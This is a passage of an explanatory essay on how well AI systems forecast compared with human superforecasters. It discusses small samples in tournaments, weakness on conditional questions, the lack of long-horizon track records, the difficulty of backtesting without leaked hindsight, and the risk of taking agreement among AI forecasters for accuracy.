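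A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares these wins to results from an exhibition rather than a stringent contest. The best AI systems are at least close to the best people on questions that resolve within months. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and a rough tie is consistent with that prediction.

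AI forecasters could ease part of the sample-size problem. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while the company FutureSearch needs about ten minutes and a few dollars. An organiser could therefore test an AI's calibration on thousands of questions. With 10,000 independent forecasts at 80%, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. But the test would only show how well the AI forecasts questions that resolve quickly, and there would still be only one outcome for AI in 2030 to check scenario probabilities against.

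The official cares most about conditional questions, such as what happens to jobs if progress is rapid, and these differ from the questions in the tournaments. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study this. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point and change one decision, which lets them see outcomes they could never observe in the real world.

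AI systems have also shared people's tendency to underestimate AI. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to adopt the views of someone who expects rapid progress doesn't solve this, because the system raises all its AI forecasts without working out the implications.

AI forecasters have no track record on questions decades ahead; the Metaculus Cup lasts only four months. Even people forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

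Researchers could in principle test an AI on the past by removing everything it knows about recent decades and asking it to forecast them, which is impossible with a person. Companies already do this over short periods by giving their systems snapshots of old data. It is hard to ensure that no later knowledge remains, and even a hint of how events turned out would make the forecasts look better than they were. A system that could predict the 2010s from the 1990s might also fail to predict a future shaped by AI, for which those decades offer few precedents.

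Until someone runs such a test, agreement between AI forecasters is easy to mistake for accuracy. An Astral Codex Ten essay asked two of them how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The same two systems gave 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The essay's author, who supports work towards such a treaty, doubted that they are good at this kind of question, and admitted rejecting their advice the first time it was unwelcome.
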